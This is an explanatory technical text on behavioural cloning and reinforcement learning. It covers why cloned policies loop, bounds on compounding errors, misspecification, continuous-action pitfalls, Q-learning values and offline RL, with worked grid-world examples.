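Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, produced loops on a star-shaped graph. A start node leads to a central root, where five paths begin, one of which leads to the goal. At every node, the teacher steps towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3. A student that can't work out which path is correct splits the 0.7 equally among the five, giving each 0.14. Returning to the start keeps its probability of 0.3, which makes it the most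 probable action at the root. A student that always takes the most probable action therefore moves back and forth between the start and the root forever.

A Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, did much the same. It reached the goal in 5.5 per cent of tests, compared with 20 per cent for choosing one path at random. Every demonstration passes through the root, so the loop arises because the network failed to learn the expert's choice there, not because the demonstrations missed that state. In a variant where the teacher sometimes explored wrong paths, sampling reduced looping, but the runs were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect student's. In another version, where the teacher chose among the paths at random and the student's errors were small, sampling raised the success rate from 44 to about 99 per cent, with runs no longer than the teacher's.

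Physical robots sometimes get stuck much like an agent bumping into the wall in a grid world. In *Improving Generative Behavior Cloning via Self-Guidance and Adaptive Chunking* (2025), a robot had to pick up an object and put it in a moving cup. With three of the four methods tested, it sometimes missed the object and then stood idle.

Many experiments report only success rates, which don't distinguish loops from other failures. When other figures are reported, they sometimes reveal loops. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, trained agents on 5×5 mazes and tested them on 100 new ones. The cloned agent solved 37 per cent of the training mazes and 2 per cent of the new ones. Gavenski and Rodrigues don't mention loops, but their scoring implies them. Each step that doesn't reach the goal subtracts 0.004 from the score, and a method that failed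 in every new maze scored exactly −4.00, so a failed run must have lasted 1,000 steps in a 5×5 maze. The cloned agent's reported score of −3.90 matches the average of two successes at about 1 point each and 98 failures at −4.

In each failed run, the agent took 1,000 steps among 25 tiles, an average of 40 visits per tile. If it always took its most probable action, it was in a loop by the 25th step. A stronger network with ten times as much training solved all the training mazes but only 53 per cent of the new ones.

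## Estimating how often the policy leaves its data and what that costs

The traces in the grid began with the agent already in an unvisited cell. To judge a cloned policy, we also need to know how often it reaches such cells and how much reward it then loses. We can estimate how often from the demonstrations, and the number of steps left in the run limits the loss.

### Missing mass

The *missing mass* at step t is the probability that the expert's next run is, at that step, in a state that no demonstration reached at that step. If p(s) is the expert's probability of being in state s at step t, the missing mass is the sum of p(s) over all the states without data. We can't compute this sum directly, because we don't know p(s) for states we have never seen. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, needs only a count:

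missing mass at step t ≈ (number of states that appear in exactly one demonstration at step t) / N

Here N is the number of demonstrations. Suppose 200 demonstrations pass through 31 different states at step 10, and 12 of those states appear in only one demonstration each. The estimate is then 12/200, or 6 per cent.

To see why this works, we can set one demonstration aside and check whether the other 199 cover its state at step 10. They fail exactly when that state appeared only once. If we repeat the check for every demonstration, 12 of the 200 fail. This estimates the missing mass for 199 demonstrations, which is on average slightly higher than for 200, by at most 1/N. Chance has a larger effect, since another 200 demonstrations could easily give a count of 8 or 16.

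A count of zero doesn't prove that nothing is missing, because a rare state that every demonstration missed adds nothing to the count.

The same check works for whole runs. We count the demonstrations that contain at least one state that no other demonstration contains at the same step. Their share of all demonstrations estimates the probability that a new run will leave the data at some point. Adding up the estimates for individual steps can give a much higher figure. For example, if one run in 200 contains a new state at each of 50 steps, the estimate for each step is 0.5 per cent and the sum is 25 per cent, but only 0.5 per cent of runs leave the data. If the policy uses the same rule at every step, a state counts as new only if no other demonstration contains it at any step.

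These figures estimate the probability that the expert's next run reaches an unvisited state, but we want that probability for the clone. The two are equal if the expert is deterministic, the clone copies every recorded action, and both run in the same environment from the same starting states. The clone then does what the expert would do until it first reaches an unvisited state. In the basic grid the estimate is zero, which is correct for the expert but too low for a clone that runs on a slippery floor or samples its actions from an imperfect fit.

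The count doesn't work for camera images, because every image appears exactly once, so the estimate is always 100 per cent. Grouping similar images gives a more sensible estimate, but only if the policy treats the images in each group alike.

Before recording any demonstrations, we can still bound the missing mass if we know the number of states, |S|. The expert is in state s with probability p(s), and N demonstrations all miss that state with probability (1 − p(s))ᴺ, so the expected missing mass is

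Σₛ p(s)(1 − p(s))ᴺ

Common states add little to this sum because the demonstrations almost certainly include them, and very rare states add little because the expert is hardly ever there. A term is largest when p(s) = 1/(N + 1), where it is at most about 0.37/N. Rajaraman and colleagues use the slightly larger constant 4/9, which gives

expected missing mass at any step ≤ 4|S|/9N

For the grid's 25 cells and 1,000 demonstrations, the bound is 1.1 per cent, although the true value is zero. The gap arises because the bound must hold even for the worst-case distribution of expert visits. Once some demonstrations have been collected, the Good–Turing estimate is usually more informative.

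The bound also applies to the average over possible datasets, and a particular dataset can have more missing mass than the bound allows. To cover that case, Rajaraman and colleagues add a term of 3√|S| ln(H/δ)/N, where δ is the accepted chance that the new bound fails. With 100 states, 10,000 demonstrations, a horizon of 50 and δ = 0.05, this raises the bound on the missing mass, averaged over the steps, from 0.4 to 2.5 per cent.

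### The cost of a first mistake

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derives a bound on a cloned policy's loss. The bound grows with the square of the horizon because a single mistake can spoil the rest of the run.

Suppose the expert earns a reward of 1 at every step, and the clone makes a mistake with probability ε at each step until its first one. After that it is lost and earns nothing. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, since the clone must get the first t − 1 steps right and then fail. It loses the reward for step t and for all later steps, H − t + 1 in total. The expected loss is therefore

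Σₜ ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹(H − t + 1) = H − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ)/ε

With H = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is about 37 steps of reward. If the policy lost reward only on the steps where it made a mistake, the loss would be Hε, or 1 step.

Replacing (1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ with 1 and H − t + 1 with H gives a simpler upper bound. Each of the H terms becomes εH, so the sum is H²ε. The table shows the three quantities for ε = 0.001.

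| Horizon | Loss if each mistake costs one step | Loss if the first mistake ends all reward | Bound H²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 70.5 | 160 |

Each time the horizon doubles, the loss in the third column nearly quadruples. This growth slows once most runs contain a mistake, because the clone's loss can't exceed H.

The bound also holds when mistakes are more likely at some steps than at others. Janson proves this with the performance difference lemma, a standard identity in reinforcement learning. In the proof, the expert acts for the first h steps and then hands over to the clone. Moving the handover one step earlier changes the result only if the clone would choose a different action from the expert at that step, and this adds at most H to the loss. Moving the handover from the end of the run to the beginning takes H of these one-step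 moves. If the clone disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the expert's steps, the expected number of disagreements is Hε, and the total loss is at most H × Hε.

The loss depends heavily on when the mistakes occur. In Janson's example, the clone errs only at the first step of the expert's path, with probability Hε, so its average error over the H steps is still ε. Even the expert gets no reward for the first step, but an error there loses the other H − 1 rewards, so the expected loss is εH(H − 1). With H = 100 and ε = 0.01, the clone always fails at the first step and loses all 99. A policy that matches the expert on 99 per cent of the expert's steps may therefore lose 1, 37 or 99 steps of reward, and we cannot tell which from its accuracy on held-out demonstrations.

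The agent loses less reward if it can return to the states in its data. Suppose it loses at most k steps of reward after a mistake before it is again as well off as the expert. The same handover argument gives a bound of kHε on the total loss. In the grid, an agent that moves at random takes 16 steps on average to return from row 2, so with H = 100 and ε = 0.01 it would lose at most about 16 steps of reward, compared with 37 for an agent that never returns. DAgger, a method in which the expert labels states the learner has reached with the right action, relies on this kind of recovery for its better guarantee, a bound on the loss that grows only in proportion to H.

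### Combining the two estimates

A clone that copies every recorded action of a deterministic expert can go wrong on the expert's path only in unvisited states. Its error rate ε is therefore at most the missing mass, averaged over the steps. Putting 4|S|/9N into H²ε gives

expected loss ≤ 4|S|H²/9N

For a task with 100 states, a horizon of 50 and a reward of at most 1 per step, 1,000 demonstrations give a bound on the missing mass of 400/9,000, or 4.4 per cent. The bound on the loss is then 2,500 × 0.044, or about 111, which is useless because the loss can't exceed 50. With 10,000 demonstrations the bound on the loss falls to about 11. Reducing it to 1 would take about 111,000 demonstrations.

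We can halve these figures by counting only the steps that remain after the clone leaves its data. If m(t) is the missing mass at step t, then

expected loss ≤ Σₜ m(t)(H − t + 1)

With m(t) at its bound of 0.0044 for every step, the sum is 0.0044 × 1,275, or about 5.6. The Good–Turing estimates can be used in the same formula. If they come to 0.1 per cent at every step, the estimated loss is at most about 1.3 of the 50. Because of the weights, a gap at step 1 can add 50 times as much loss as an equal gap at step 50, so it makes sense to vary the starting states first when collecting more data.

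An expert that chooses its actions at random makes the analysis harder, because the clone's action frequencies differ slightly from the expert's even in states with data. Rajaraman and colleagues deal with this by comparing two policies. In each state with data, both take the action from the first demonstration that visited it. In a state without data, the first policy picks an action uniformly at random and the second samples one from the expert's policy. Averaged over datasets, the first policy has the same expected reward as MIMIC-EMP, which copies the recorded frequencies, and the second has the same expected reward as the expert. The two policies differ only in runs that reach a state without data, which happens with probability at most |S|H ln(N)/N.

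Multiplying by H gives a loss of at most |S|H² ln(N)/N. In the example with 10,000 demonstrations, this bound is about 230, so it is useless again. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on the number of available actions.

### A world in which the square is unavoidable

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no learning method can avoid the upper bound's H² factor in every environment. They built a family of environments in which every method loses at least a constant times |S|H²/N, up to the maximum loss of H.

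In these environments, one bad state is absorbing and gives no reward. In every other state, the expert's action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a randomly drawn state, while any other action leads to the bad state. Of the remaining |S| − 1 states, one is common and each of the others is drawn with probability 1/(N + 1), which maximizes the expected missing mass. The expert's action is chosen separately at random for each state and step, so data from one state or step give no information about another.

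The demonstrations miss any given rare state at a given step about 37 per cent of the time. When the clone meets such a state, it has to guess between two actions. It guesses wrong half the time, and after a wrong guess it receives no more reward. For 100 states, 10,000 demonstrations and a horizon of 50, the missing mass is about 0.36 per cent, so the chance of a mistake is 0.18 per cent per step. The formula for the first mistake then gives an expected loss of about 2.2 out of 50. The upper bound of 5.7 is less than three times this loss.

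In this worst case, letting the learner query the expert during N practice runs doesn't help. If the learner ignores the expert's advice once, it falls into the bad state and learns nothing more from that run. The best it can do is follow the expert throughout, which produces an ordinary demonstration. Behavioural cloning is therefore as good as any interactive method here, up to a constant factor. A learner that knows how actions change the state can do better, and MIMIC-MD uses this knowledge to reduce the H² factor to H³ᐟ².

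Ross and Bagnell's older example of quadratic growth in loss supports a weaker conclusion. Its policy errs with probability ε and loses about H²ε, but Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behavioural cloning would not produce that policy. In that example, a single demonstration covers everything the clone needs, so its loss is exactly zero. The example proves that a policy with error rate ε can lose about H²ε, but whether cloning makes errors at that rate depends on the data.

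### Rates that do not depend on the horizon

In 2024, Foster and colleagues reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss can have a guarantee that does not depend on the horizon, H. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) restates the result for rewards between 0 and 1 per step. Leaving out constants, the lost reward is at most H ln|Π|/N for a deterministic expert, where |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from. The bound still contains H because the total reward can be as large as H, and the H disappears if we measure the lost reward as a fraction of the maximum.

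For deterministic policies, we can derive a bound of this kind by counting whole runs instead of steps:

1. Assume that the expert's policy is among the |Π| candidates. Call a candidate bad if it would disagree with the expert at least once in more than a fraction δ of the expert's runs.
2. A bad candidate agrees with all N demonstrations with probability at most (1 − δ)ᴺ, which is less than e^(−δN).
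3. There are at most |Π| bad candidates, so the probability that any of them fits all the data is at most |Π|e^(−δN).
4. To make this probability 5 per cent, set δ = (ln|Π| + ln 20)/N.
5. With 95 per cent confidence, then, any candidate that fits the data retraces the expert's run in all but a fraction δ of cases. It can lose at most H in each of the others, so its expected loss is at most δH.

The horizon can still affect the bound through the number of candidate policies. With 100 states, four actions, a horizon of 50 and 10,000 demonstrations, there are 4¹⁰⁰ candidates if the policy uses the same rule at every step. Then ln|Π| is about 139, which gives δ = 0.014 and a loss of at most 0.7 out of 50. If the policy has a separate rule for each step, there are 4⁵⁰⁰⁰ candidates, ln|Π| is 50 times as large, and the bound on the loss rises to about 35.

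This resolves most of the conflict with |S|H²/N. With a separate rule for each step, ln|Π| equals |S|H ln|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. The bound H ln|Π|/N then becomes |S|H² ln|A|/N, which is the rate from Rajaraman and colleagues with an extra ln|A|. One factor of H comes from the range of the total reward and the other from learning H separate rules. The second factor is necessary in the lower bound's environments because their expert follows an unrelated rule at each step. If the expert used one rule throughout, a demonstration that visited a state at step 3 would also show the clone what to do there at step 40.

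One rule shared across all time steps describes many real tasks better than a separate rule for each step. A robot grasping a cup, for example, doesn't need a new way of grasping at each step. Longer demonstrations then contain more data about the same rule, so the error per step falls as the horizon H grows, which cancels one factor of H in H²ε.

For an expert that acts at random, the bound becomes H√(ln|Π|/N), so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. Cao and Xie report that Foster and colleagues proved this slower rate unavoidable if the expert may be suboptimal. The faster rate for MIMIC-EMP is consistent with this because Rajaraman and colleagues bound the average gap between expert and clone over many datasets. Suppose the expert tosses a fair coin between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0. If the clone learns from 100 recorded tosses, its frequency for the better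 action will typically be off by about 0.05 in either direction. These gains and losses cancel when averaged over many datasets, but a person with only one dataset may still have a clone that earns 0.05 less than the expert.

### Errors that more data cannot remove

The counting argument assumed that the expert's policy is among the candidates. *Misspecification* means that it isn't. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) divides a learner's shortfall into three parts. Optimisation error arises when training doesn't find the best candidate policy, finite-sample error comes from having too few demonstrations, and misspecification error remains even with perfect training and unlimited data.

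Misspecification is common in robotics. A self-driving car may not be able to read a police officer's hand signals at a junction as a human driver can. A robot arm without a sense of touch can bring a peg close to a hole and then fail to insert it, where a person would feel the contact. Even a robot of the same make as the one that recorded the demonstrations may have worn joints or slightly different link lengths.

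This kind of error brings back the squared dependence on the horizon, because more data can't reduce ε below some minimum. Suppose the clone makes a mistake in one step out of 1,000, however much data it has, and never recovers from one. It loses about 2.5 per cent of the expert's reward with a horizon of 50, and about 20 per cent with a horizon of 450. In the well-specified case with a shared rule, the bound on that percentage would be the same for both horizons.

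Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, looked for this pattern in three simulated walking and running tasks. Their expert saw the simulator's full internal state, while the clone saw only the last three observations, so it sometimes lacked information the expert had. They varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps and measured the shortfall as a share of the maximum reward, divided by the average error in predicting the expert's actions. On this scale, a shortfall that rises linearly with the horizon means that errors compound. The clone's shortfall depended strongly on the horizon, while the shortfall of a policy trained with DAgger depended on it less.

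Foster and colleagues found that the horizon mattered little in similar tasks when the clone could represent the expert. Song and colleagues conclude that misspecification may be a more fundamental cause of compounding errors than a shortage of demonstrations. The evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing two studies with different set-ups. An experiment that changed only what the clone could see would be a stronger test.

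Their theory does show how a gap in perception can produce such a floor. Suppose a sensor may give a misleading reading with a small probability δ at each step. If the environment is deterministic, earlier readings help identify the clone's true state, and uncertainty about it shrinks quickly during the run. A clone that uses its whole history well can then keep its loss to the order of δ times the maximum reward, whatever the horizon. But if the environment moves to a random new state at every step, earlier readings contain no information about the present one. With δ = 0.01 and an independent 1 per cent chance of a mistake at each step, about 63 per cent of 100-step runs contain at least one mistake, regardless of the number of demonstrations or the length of the clone's memory.

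If a policy's error on held-out demonstrations keeps falling as the dataset grows, finite-sample error is still a large part of the problem. If it levels off well above zero, the cause may be misspecification, incomplete training or an expert that acts at random. In the last case, the remaining error may do no harm.

### Continuous actions

All the bounds so far count any action that differs from the expert's as a mistake. This makes little sense for a steering angle, where a clone that outputs 2.001° would be wrong if the expert steered 2°. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) give a simple example in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. From n exact samples of an unknown function that never changes faster than its input, a learner can predict new values to within about 1/n, but in the worst case it has zero probability of predicting a new value exactly.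 The error rate ε is then 1, so the bound H²ε is useless however much data the learner has.

The alternative is to measure the errors and track how they grow. Suppose the clone adds an error of 0.001 at each step, and the system multiplies any existing deviation by a factor a. If a is 0.9, old errors fade and the total deviation never exceeds 0.01. If a is 1, the deviation reaches 0.1 after 100 steps. If a is 1.05, the deviation grows exponentially, which is much faster than quadratic growth, and reaches 2.6 after 100 steps and about 346 after 200.

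A cloned policy can make deviations grow even in a stable system, where they would fade on their own. Simchowitz and colleagues proved this by constructing problems in which deviations fade both when nobody acts and when the expert is in control. In these problems, the cloned policy's loss over H steps is at least a constant times 1.05ᴴ times the best achievable training error, until it reaches a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. At that rate, going from 100 to 200 steps requires a training error about 130 times smaller to keep the same bound.

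The difficulty is that the clone doesn't know how the system responds to its actions. A pair of one-dimensional systems shows how this can go wrong. Let x be the deviation from the intended path and u the action:

- In system A, the next deviation is 0.5x + u, and A's expert chooses u = −0.6x. The result is −0.1x, so the deviation almost vanishes.
- In system B, the next deviation is 0.5x − u, and B's expert chooses u = 0.6x. The result is again −0.1x.

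Both systems are stable without any action, because a deviation x shrinks to 0.5x at each step. But if A's expert controls system B, the next deviation is 0.5x + 0.6x = 1.1x, so it grows by 10 per cent per step. A deviation of 0.001 becomes 0.12 after 50 steps and 13.8 after 100. The same happens with B's expert in system A.

If the demonstrations never stray from the path, x is always 0 and the two systems produce identical data. In this small example, the clone could stay safe by doing nothing. In the full construction, which has more dimensions, doing nothing would contradict the expert's demonstrated actions. Any smooth policy that imitates well on the recorded states then makes one of the two systems unstable.

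In a simulation of such a system, a standard network trained on squared error drifted further and further from the expert's path. Sending random actions or no actions produced larger deviations at first, but these didn't build up. In the end, both did better than every policy trained on the demonstrations.

The theorem covers any method that learns only from recorded data, even if it also sees the rewards, as long as the policy is smooth, has no memory and adds the same amount of randomness in every state. Policies that commit to several actions at a time, or whose randomness varies with the state, can avoid its worst case. So can ordinary cloning if the expert's runs are spread widely enough around the path. If the system itself can be unstable, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for some problems no policy learned from demonstrations alone avoids exponential error growth. These are worst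 cases, and the theorems don't estimate how many real robots face similar conditions. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives an even steeper worst case for smooth deterministic systems, where errors can grow as 2ᴴ.

Many recent robot policies turn continuous actions into discrete ones, so that they can use the same kind of network as a language model. This is called *quantisation*, and it replaces each action with the nearest of a limited set of values. The clone can then match the expert's rounded action exactly, which makes the logarithmic loss usable again, but rounding adds an error of its own that no amount of data removes. For an expert that acts at random, Cao and Xie show that the total loss is at most of the order of

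H√(ln|Π|/N) + H²ε_q

where ε_q is the average size of the rounding error. They also prove that, for some problems, the loss from rounding is at least of the order of Hε_q. Suppose an action lies between −1 and 1 and the policy divides this range into 256 equal bins. Rounding to the middle of a bin changes the action by at most 0.0039. With a horizon of 50 and constants left out, the rounding term is between 0.2 and 9.8 of the 50. A variant that also learns a model of the environment attains the lower rate.

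The upper bound holds if deviations fade under the expert's control and the policy's action probabilities change only gradually from one state to the next. The second condition is stricter than ordinary smoothness. A policy that steers exactly 2° in one state and exactly 2.001° in the next is smooth in the usual sense, but its action probabilities change completely because the two states share no action. Because the second condition is so strict, the bound doesn't contradict the exponential result. For a deterministic expert, Cao and Xie use a looser condition that ignores small differences between actions, and evenly spaced bins can satisfy it.

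Some systems instead learn their set of values from the data to minimize the average rounding error. If the expert almost never steers at 2.02°, a learned scheme could round 2.01° to 2° and 2.02° to 15° with hardly any effect on its average error. If the car then drifts slightly into a state where the right angle is 2.02°, the policy swerves. Cao and Xie construct a stable system in which a learned scheme has a tiny average error on the expert's data, but the policy still loses a fixed share of the total reward, even with unlimited demonstrations. Evenly spaced bins prevent such jumps because they never move an action by more than half the width of a bin.

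## Why a reinforcement learning agent usually escapes, and when it does not

In (5,2), the cell above the goal, a cloned policy whose fallback action is "right" keeps moving into the wall until the episode reaches its step limit. An agent that learned the same grid by reinforcement learning will usually move down and reach the goal, because it tried actions in that cell during training and estimated their values.

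### The Bellman equation

The value of an action, written Q(s,a), is the discounted return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The value of a state, V(s), is the value of its best action. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, links the value of an action to the values one step later:

Q(s,a) = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)

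Here r is the reward for the move, s′ is the state it leads to, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. If chance affects the outcome, the right-hand side becomes an average over the possible outcomes. No rewards follow the goal, so its value is 0.

With a discount below 1, as Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains, only the optimal values satisfy this equation everywhere. For the 5×5 grid we can find them by working backwards from the goal. Entering it earns 1, and each extra move multiplies that by γ = 0.9, so a cell d moves away has the value 0.9ᵈ⁻¹:

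```
row 5   .48   .53   .59   .66   .73
row 4   .53   .59   .66   .73   .81
row 3   .59   .66   .73   .81   .90
row 2   .66   .73   .81   .90  1.00
row 1   .73   .81   .90  1.00    G
col       1     2     3     4     5
```

The values of the actions follow from the cells they lead to:

| Cell | Down | Right | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5,2) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| (3,2) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

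In (5,2), moving right hits the wall and leaves the agent where it was, so the move is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Moving up or left leads to a cell worth 0.9, so either move is worth 0.81. In (3,2), moving down or right leads to a cell worth 0.9, while moving up or left leads to a cell worth 0.73.

A computer with a map of the grid can find these numbers by *value iteration*. It sets every value to zero, then repeatedly applies the equation to all the cells. The first pass gives (4,1) and (5,2) their value of 1, and the second gives their neighbours 0.9. Eight passes are enough, because the farthest cell is eight moves from the goal.

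### How Q-learning finds the values by practice

Q-learning needs no map. After each move, the agent adjusts its estimate for the action it just took:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The term in brackets is the difference between the action's value as estimated from the latest move and the current estimate. The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference the agent corrects. Nothing in the basic grid is random, so we can use η = 1, which replaces the old estimate with the new one.

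Suppose all the estimates start at zero and three practice runs happen to end by the same route:

1. In the first run the agent wanders, and every update gives 0 until it moves down from (5,2) into the goal. The estimate for "down" in (5,2) becomes 1.
2. In the second run it moves right from (4,2) into (5,2). The estimate for that move becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
3. In the third run it moves right from (3,2) into (4,2), and that move gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

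The agent learns the values of bad moves in the same way. If it bumps into the wall at (5,2) after the first run, its estimate for "right" becomes 0.9, below the 1 for "down". Murphy traces five runs in a corridor of three cells with the goal at the bottom. By the fourth run, the agent has also tried moving up from the two lower cells. It has learned that moving up is worth 0.81 in one cell, where moving down is worth 1, and 0.73 in the other, where moving down is worth 0.9.

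The update uses the best next action even if the agent then takes a different one. The agent can therefore explore, taking suboptimal actions, and still learn the optimal values. Under the common ε-greedy rule, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value.

At the start of training, all the agent's estimates are zero. If it breaks ties at random, it takes about 95 steps on average to reach the goal from (1,1), or about four visits per cell, unevenly spread. Later, when its best estimates lead straight along row 1, an agent with ε = 0.1 still steps up into row 2 in about one run out of ten. A thousand such runs give it about a hundred returns from row 2 to learn from, whereas a thousand demonstrations in the basic grid contain none.

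Q-learning is guaranteed to converge to the exact values only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate falls at a suitable pace. No set of demonstrations comes close to that coverage.

### Why exact values rule out loops

A *greedy* agent always takes the action with the highest value. In the grid, only the last move earns a reward, so for every earlier move the Bellman equation reduces to V(s) = 0.9 V(s′). The next cell is therefore worth V(s)/0.9, about 11 per cent more than the current one. Because the value rises with each of these moves, the agent can never return to a cell it has left, so it cannot loop. The grid has only eight different values, so a greedy agent reaches the goal in at most eight moves.

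A loop without rewards has a value of 0 however long it lasts, while any cell with a route to the goal has a value above 0. If bumping into the wall were the best action in (5,2), the cell's value would satisfy V = 0.9V, so V would be 0. Bumping into the wall therefore can't be the best action if the agent can reach the goal from (5,2).

On a slippery floor, the value rises only on average with each step, so the agent may revisit a cell. It still can't stay forever in a set of cells without rewards, because their value would then be zero. This argument doesn't rule out getting stuck in an absorbing state such as lava, where every action does have a value of zero.

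An agent that keeps learning after training can also escape some loops that its errors cause. Suppose that in (5,2) it estimates the value of "right" as 1.02 instead of 0.9, and correctly estimates the value of "down" as 1. If its estimates are frozen, it bumps into the wall forever. If it keeps updating a table with η = 0.1, each bump moves the estimate for "right" a tenth of the way towards 0.9 times its current value, which multiplies it by 0.99. After two bumps the estimate is 0.9997, which is below 1, so the agent goes down.

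### When the argument fails

The discount is essential because, with γ = 1 and no penalty for moving, an agent that wastes a step can still collect the full reward later. Murphy shows this in the three-cell corridor, where both actions in the middle cell have value 1. In the 5×5 grid, all 96 combinations of cell and action have value 1. A program that breaks ties in the order left, right, up, down therefore sends the agent into the wall at the starting cell forever, even though every value is correct.

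A penalty for each move also breaks the ties. If every move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal adds nothing, "down" in (5,2) is worth −1, "right" −2, and "up" and "left" −3. The longer a loop lasts, the lower the agent's total reward now is.

A discount very close to 1 avoids exact ties, but a small estimation error can still reverse the order of two actions. With γ = 0.999, "down" and "right" in (5,2) differ by only 0.001. A very low discount causes the same problem far from the goal. With γ = 0.5, the best action in the top left corner is worth 0.0078 and bumping into the wall is worth 0.0039.

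A reward inside a loop can make looping the best policy. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent given an extra reward for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Suppose the designer of our grid gives a bonus of 0.25 whenever the agent arrives in (4,1) from another cell. From there the agent can finish for a reward of 1, or keep stepping left and coming back forever. The second plan is worth 0.225 + 0.225 × 0.81 + ..., or about 1.18, so even an agent with perfect value estimates never finishes.

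*Potential-based shaping* is a safe way to give such hints. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. With Φ = 0.25 in (4,1) and 0 elsewhere, arriving there adds 0.225 and leaving subtracts 0.25, so going back and forth loses reward. Murphy cites a proof that bonuses of this form change the total only by a constant, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

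States the agent never explored keep their initial estimates. After the first successful run above, only one of the 96 estimates is positive. An agent that stopped training then would have learned the right action in one cell, whereas the clone has learned it in four. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh describe a similar stage in another maze, where the only positive values after one success lie on the path to the goal.

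If all four estimates in a cell are zero, the agent has no preferred action there, like a clone with an empty row in its table. Further learning may not help, because a bump gives 0.9 × 0 = 0 and the tie remains. Starting all the estimates at 1 solves this problem during learning, because the first bump lowers "left" to 0.9 and the agent tries something else. But if learning stops before the agent has visited a cell, the estimates for that cell are still tied.

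An agent that always trains from (1,1) can have such gaps even after many runs. Once it has learned to return from row 2, it needs three exploratory moves in a row to climb straight from there to row 5. With ε = 0.1, each move has a probability of 0.025, so the chance of all three is about 1 in 64,000. The agent therefore learns about row 5 almost entirely from its early wandering. An agent that starts as a good clone and then practises with little exploration would skip that wandering.

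Large problems need a neural network instead of a table to estimate values, and its estimates can be wrong in states the agent seldom visits. Training may even make them diverge. Murphy describes a classic example, Baird's counterexample, which has seven states and no rewards, so every true value is zero. The value function could represent this exactly by setting its weights to zero, but when it learns from data recorded by a different policy, the weights grow without limit. The danger comes from combining an approximate value function, updates that rely on its own estimates, and data from another policy, which together are known as the deadly triad.

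Agents trained by reinforcement learning do get stuck in practice. Examples are the clothing agent of Ghosh and colleagues, which repeated the same wrong guess on new pictures, and the simulated robot that turned right forever.

### Learning values from a fixed dataset

*Offline reinforcement learning* estimates values from recordings, without any practice. Unlike cloning, it needs rewards, so each record contains a state, an action, the reward and the next state.

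Suppose the recordings are the expert's demonstrations in the basic grid. Applying the Q-learning update to them repeatedly gives "right" its correct value in each of the four cells of row 1. The other 92 of the 96 combinations have no data. The offline learner therefore has learned values for exactly the actions the clone copies, and for none of the actions in (3,2).

An offline learner can even do worse than the clone, because the maximum in its update includes actions that nobody recorded. *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood* (2025) aims to reduce this problem. Suppose a network estimates the value of "up" in (3,1) at 1.2. The update then raises "right" in (2,1) to 1.08 and "right" in (1,1) to 0.97, and a greedy agent leaves row 1 at (3,1). An offline learner can't correct the estimate by trying "up" and finding that it is worth less, as a practising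 agent would.

The usual remedy is *pessimism*, which lowers the value of actions with little data. Some methods subtract a penalty that shrinks as the number of recordings grows, and others forbid rarely recorded actions. With a penalty of 0.5/√n, where n is the number of recordings, or 1 if there are none, the value of "up" in (3,1) falls from 1.2 to 0.7. "Right" has a thousand recordings, so its value falls only from 0.9 to about 0.88, and the agent stays on the expert's path.

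Pessimism can make an agent reject a good action because it is rare in the data. If an action worth 0.9 appears four times and one worth 0.75 appears a hundred times, this penalty reduces their values to 0.65 and 0.70, and the agent picks the worse one. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) mentions this kind of bias as a drawback of conservative Q-learning (CQL), a widely used pessimistic method.

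Pessimism also doesn't help an agent that is already in (3,2). All four actions there have a count of zero and get the same penalty, so their values in a table remain tied, and an agent using a network still takes the action with the highest guessed value. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* proves a general version of this limit for runs with a total reward of at most 1. With expert data and no further assumptions, every offline method loses at least a constant times |S|H/N in the worst case, and cloning matches that bound apart from logarithmic factors. The proof adapts the worst-case world of Rajaraman and colleagues, in which an agent gets no more reward after one wrong guess.

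### What imperfect data adds

Offline reinforcement learning gains its advantage when the recordings contain more than the expert's best runs. Suppose they also include a failed run that starts in (3,5), goes down to (3,1) and then turns left, away from the goal. The expert's data give "right" in (3,1) a value of 0.9. The update passes this value up the column, so "down" in (3,5) gets 0.59. The learner now has a complete route from (3,5) to the goal, although no recorded run followed all of it.

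A clone trained on the same data picks both "left" and "right" in (3,1), in proportion to how often each was recorded there. Filtered cloning, which copies only the successful runs, removes the wrong turn but also discards everything recorded in column 3. Kumar, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *Should I use offline RL or imitation learning?*, call joining recorded pieces "stitching" and regard it as the main strength of methods that learn values.

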